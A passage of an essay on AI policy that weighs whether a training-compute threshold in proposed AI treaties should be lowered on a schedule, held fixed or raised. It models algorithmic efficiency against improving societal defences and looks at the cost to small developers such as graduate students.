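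The cutoff for the presumption could therefore fall on a schedule, but it would be better to hold the floor at 10²² FLOP until tests show that models near it are becoming dangerous. Regulators could check by testing a sample of small published models each year. If the floor instead fell threefold each year, after four years it would be about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $120 worth of computing at MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP. Thousands of students and hobbyists would then have to notify a regulator about models that are almost all harmless, and many would ignore the rule.

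### The case for holding or raising the number

The case for lowering the threshold depends on the tolerable level of capability staying the same, but that level could rise if society's defences improve. Better vaccines, faster outbreak detection and more secure software would all reduce the harm a given model could do. Anthropic's framework proposes public investment in such defences alongside its rules for developers. If defences improve quickly enough, a fixed threshold might stay about right or become too strict.

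This can be put in numbers. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. Suppose also that better defences raise the most capable tolerable model by an amount that would take *d* times more compute each year with unchanged methods. The right cap after *t* years is then

*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) × (*d* / *r*)^*t*.

A fixed cap is correct only if *d* equals *r*. With *r* at 3 and *d* at 1.5, the cap should halve each year. Nobody has measured *d*, and it surely differs between harms, but anyone who defends a fixed cap has to assume that defences will keep pace with one of the fastest-moving technologies.

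Defences are unlikely to catch up with attacks in every field. Anthropic notes that stockpiles, disease surveillance and hardened infrastructure take years to build. Scher and colleagues argue that some technologies may always favour the attacker, with biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, as they might in computer security, there could be a period when AI can attack systems that nobody has yet secured.

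*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* partly supports the optimists. Large developers normally reach a new capability before small ones because they have more compute at any level of efficiency, and defenders can use the interval to prepare. But a training cap removes much of that interval. If nobody may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest company and a small one with a million dollars can reach the same new capability at about the same time. The early-warning argument is therefore stronger for a rule that limits only release, since large developers could still train ahead of everyone else and defenders could study the results.

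Another reason to keep the threshold fixed is that equally capable models may already be public. At the threefold rate, nobody could match DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 10²⁴ FLOP until about two years after its release. Until then, lowering a cap of 10²⁴ would mostly prevent people from training models weaker than one they can download. Alexander expected open models to match Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months of July 2026 if trends held, so public models could be considerably more capable by the time any treaty began.

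This is a good argument for delaying the first reduction, but not for keeping the threshold fixed indefinitely. Once new methods make models at the threshold more capable than the best public ones, each further improvement gives attackers something they do not already have. Using the argument to raise the threshold would have the same flaw as OpenAI's marginal-risk standard, because each release would justify the next.

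The most persuasive objection to continued cuts is their effect on small developers. If a cap that began at 10²⁴ FLOP were cut threefold each year, after four years it would forbid a training run that costs about $12,000 at MIRI's price. Alexander estimates that the price of chip performance falls about 30% a year, which would lower the cost to about $3,000. A treaty that at first restricted companies and well-funded laboratories would by then also restrict graduate students.

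Supporters of the cuts can reply that the danger depends on the model, not on who trains it. If $3,000 of computing could produce what costs a million dollars today, the student's model would deserve the same scrutiny as the company's. The MIRI draft also lets the technical body exempt uses such as medical technology, and people could still run existing models. These are fair points, but they assume that the cuts match real progress. If the schedule cuts the threshold threefold while real progress is only 1.6-fold, the treaty would end up forbidding the student a model that, by today's methods, takes less than a tenth of the computing needed to train the models it first set out to forbid. Such a mistake would delay the student by a few weeks if the rule only required a cheap test before publication, but a ban on training would prevent the research altogether.
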